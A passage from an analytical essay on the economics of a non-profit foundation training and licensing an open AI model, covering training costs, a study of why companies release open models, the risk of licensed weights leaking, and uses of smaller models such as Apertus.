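| Preparing data and paying its owners | $20 million | $100 million |
| Total | $288 million | $667 million |

The donations promised to Current AI, a little over $400 million, would cover the frugal budget once but not the generous one. Current AI also has other projects to fund. If it reached its goal of $2.5 billion over five years, it could pay for eight models on the frugal budget or three on the generous one. GPT-NL's entire public budget would cover about a tenth of the final training run.

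The leading companies spend far more. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A $139 million run is about 1.4% of that. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic's spending also covers running its models for customers. But Anthropic can afford to repeat a failed run, while a foundation on the frugal budget could not.

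The cost of keeping up may also rise. Nesov, an outsider, guesses that Anthropic's next large model, whose training it has delayed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. By the same arithmetic, that would cost roughly $2.1 billion. However, better training methods make any given level of ability cheaper to reach. A foundation could therefore aim to stay a year or so behind the frontier at a fairly steady cost, but matching it would probably take a much larger and growing budget.

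### Why companies give models away

A foundation would have to charge for models while companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek give theirs away. Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to work out why in *Competing for the Future of AI*. They studied 95 open models that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team released between July 2023 and October 2025. They counted how many developers on Hugging Face built on each model each month. They also scored each model's openness from 0 to 1, based on six features such as its licence and how much its maker disclosed about the data.

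They found that more open models generally attract more developers, but that the effect shrinks as models get better. In their equation, the effect of openness on adoption is proportional to 6.453 − 14.923*q*, where *q* is the model's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect reaches zero at a quality of about 0.43, and the best model in their data scored 0.575. One possible reason is that few developers can run the largest models themselves, so most gain less from having the weights.

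Jamison and Yu also looked at successive versions of the same companies' models. Having a hundred more developers build on one version was associated with a gain of about 0.05 in the next version's quality. They think a company learns from what outside developers do with its model, such as reporting faults and publishing training data.

Finally, they asked what would make the companies' choices rational. They weighed the estimated cost of openness, such as helping rivals, against its immediate benefits, such as selling related services. The immediate benefits covered less than half of the cost. Jamison and Yu infer that the companies expect the rest to come later, when better models win them a larger share of the market. Only Qwen showed a clear short-term gain. (Alibaba sells cloud computing, including access to Qwen models.)

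The conclusion is plausible, but the numbers behind it are fragile. Jamison and Yu had no data on the companies' profits, so they assumed that the companies choose well and calculated how large the future benefits must be to justify those choices. When estimating the costs, they assumed a value of 2.5 for each developer who adopts a model, but their next step produced a value of 0.03. When they tried repeating the calculation until the two values agreed, the results were unstable. The link between adoption and later quality is based on only 62 pairs of models.

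If they are broadly right, a foundation faces competitors who can afford to lose money on each model in the hope of dominating the market later. The foundation could not count on the same reward, because it has no cloud business to promote and a non-profit set up to serve many developers shouldn't try to dominate them. Donors or licensees would have to pay for each new model.

Charging for licences would also reduce the number of developers who use the model, so the foundation would learn less from them. Close contact with licensees could make up for some of this, because a company that pays for support has a reason to report faults in detail.

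But a foundation with secure funding could keep supplying models if companies stopped releasing theirs openly, and its licences would then be worth much more. Jamison and Yu found that companies tend to be less open with models closer to the frontier, where they can earn more by selling access.

### Good enough to license and good enough to misuse

A model that can do difficult work for paying customers can also do it for criminals. A weaker model is safer, but customers may ignore it. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus for answering residents' questions about the city, but told Ibrahim it had not yet used Apertus for clients because the model did not seem ready.

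A leak of the foundation's model would give attackers almost nothing new if the model were slightly weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Customers would have more reason to pay for a model much stronger than any free one, but attackers would also have more reason to steal it. The safest position is therefore just behind the best free model, but staying there would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Recovering the cost from licences would make a leak more likely, because the foundation would need many licensees. The frugal budget is $144 million a year over two years. If every licensee paid $60,000 a year, like the start-up in the earlier example, the foundation would need 2,400 of them. At the 1% yearly risk per licensee assumed earlier, at least one leak would be practically certain. If licensees paid $640,000 each, the average for Wikimedia Enterprise's customers, 225 would be enough, but the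 chance of a leak would still be about 90% a year. To avoid this, the foundation would have to rely on donors, find a few very large customers, or keep the weights and sell access to a hosted service.

Quality and safety conflict most in programming, which businesses value highly and which is hard to separate from hacking. Apertus is weakest at programming, reasoning and tasks that take many steps, all of which an attacker would need for hacking. If its developers fix those weaknesses, the model will become more useful to both customers and attackers.

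### Models that need not match the frontier

Supporters of a foundation can reply that many customers don't need a frontier model. In an announcement by the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, CSCS (2026), Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Apertus is meant to give organisations a model they can inspect and build on.

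The migration office of the Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, handles personal documents in several languages and needs accurate translations that stay private. Artificialy fine-tuned the smaller Apertus model for the canton, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. About 40% of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, compared with an estimated 10% for most current models. Artificialy says it often prefers Apertus for translating between Switzerland's national languages, though it earns money from such projects.

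Small models are also much cheaper to train. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. At the price and speed assumed for the larger run, the computing would cost about $1 million, so a foundation could train a separate model for each of several languages or professions. Staff and data would then be the main expenses.

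Other customers want to be able to check how a model was trained. AI Singapore chose Apertus partly because its researchers need to know exactly what data a model learned from. CSCS reports that medical researchers have built on Apertus. It also says that Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses the model to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have changed their position. The Apertus team asks people to accept a use policy before they download version 1.5, which gives the team a way to send them updates. A foundation could do the same without charging for the weights.

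Actual use of Apertus is still modest. People have downloaded it more than four million times, but one person can download a model many times. Its community manager told Ibrahim that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments, though he may not hear of most of them.

Some public tasks also require a more capable model than a small budget can buy. Liip found that Apertus 1.5 follows instructions better than the first version and more often declines to answer when it lacks information. But it still lags behind commercial models at keeping to the sources it is given, which matters a lot when a city uses a model to answer residents' questions. In one test it gave the wrong population for Zurich, partly because the search software had supplied an outdated source. Improving the search software would fix such mistakes more cheaply than using a larger model.

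Specialised models could justify a foundation as a public service, but a small model won't draw many software companies away from Kimi K3.1 Pro. To compete for those companies, the foundation would still need to raise the money for a large model and protect its weights.
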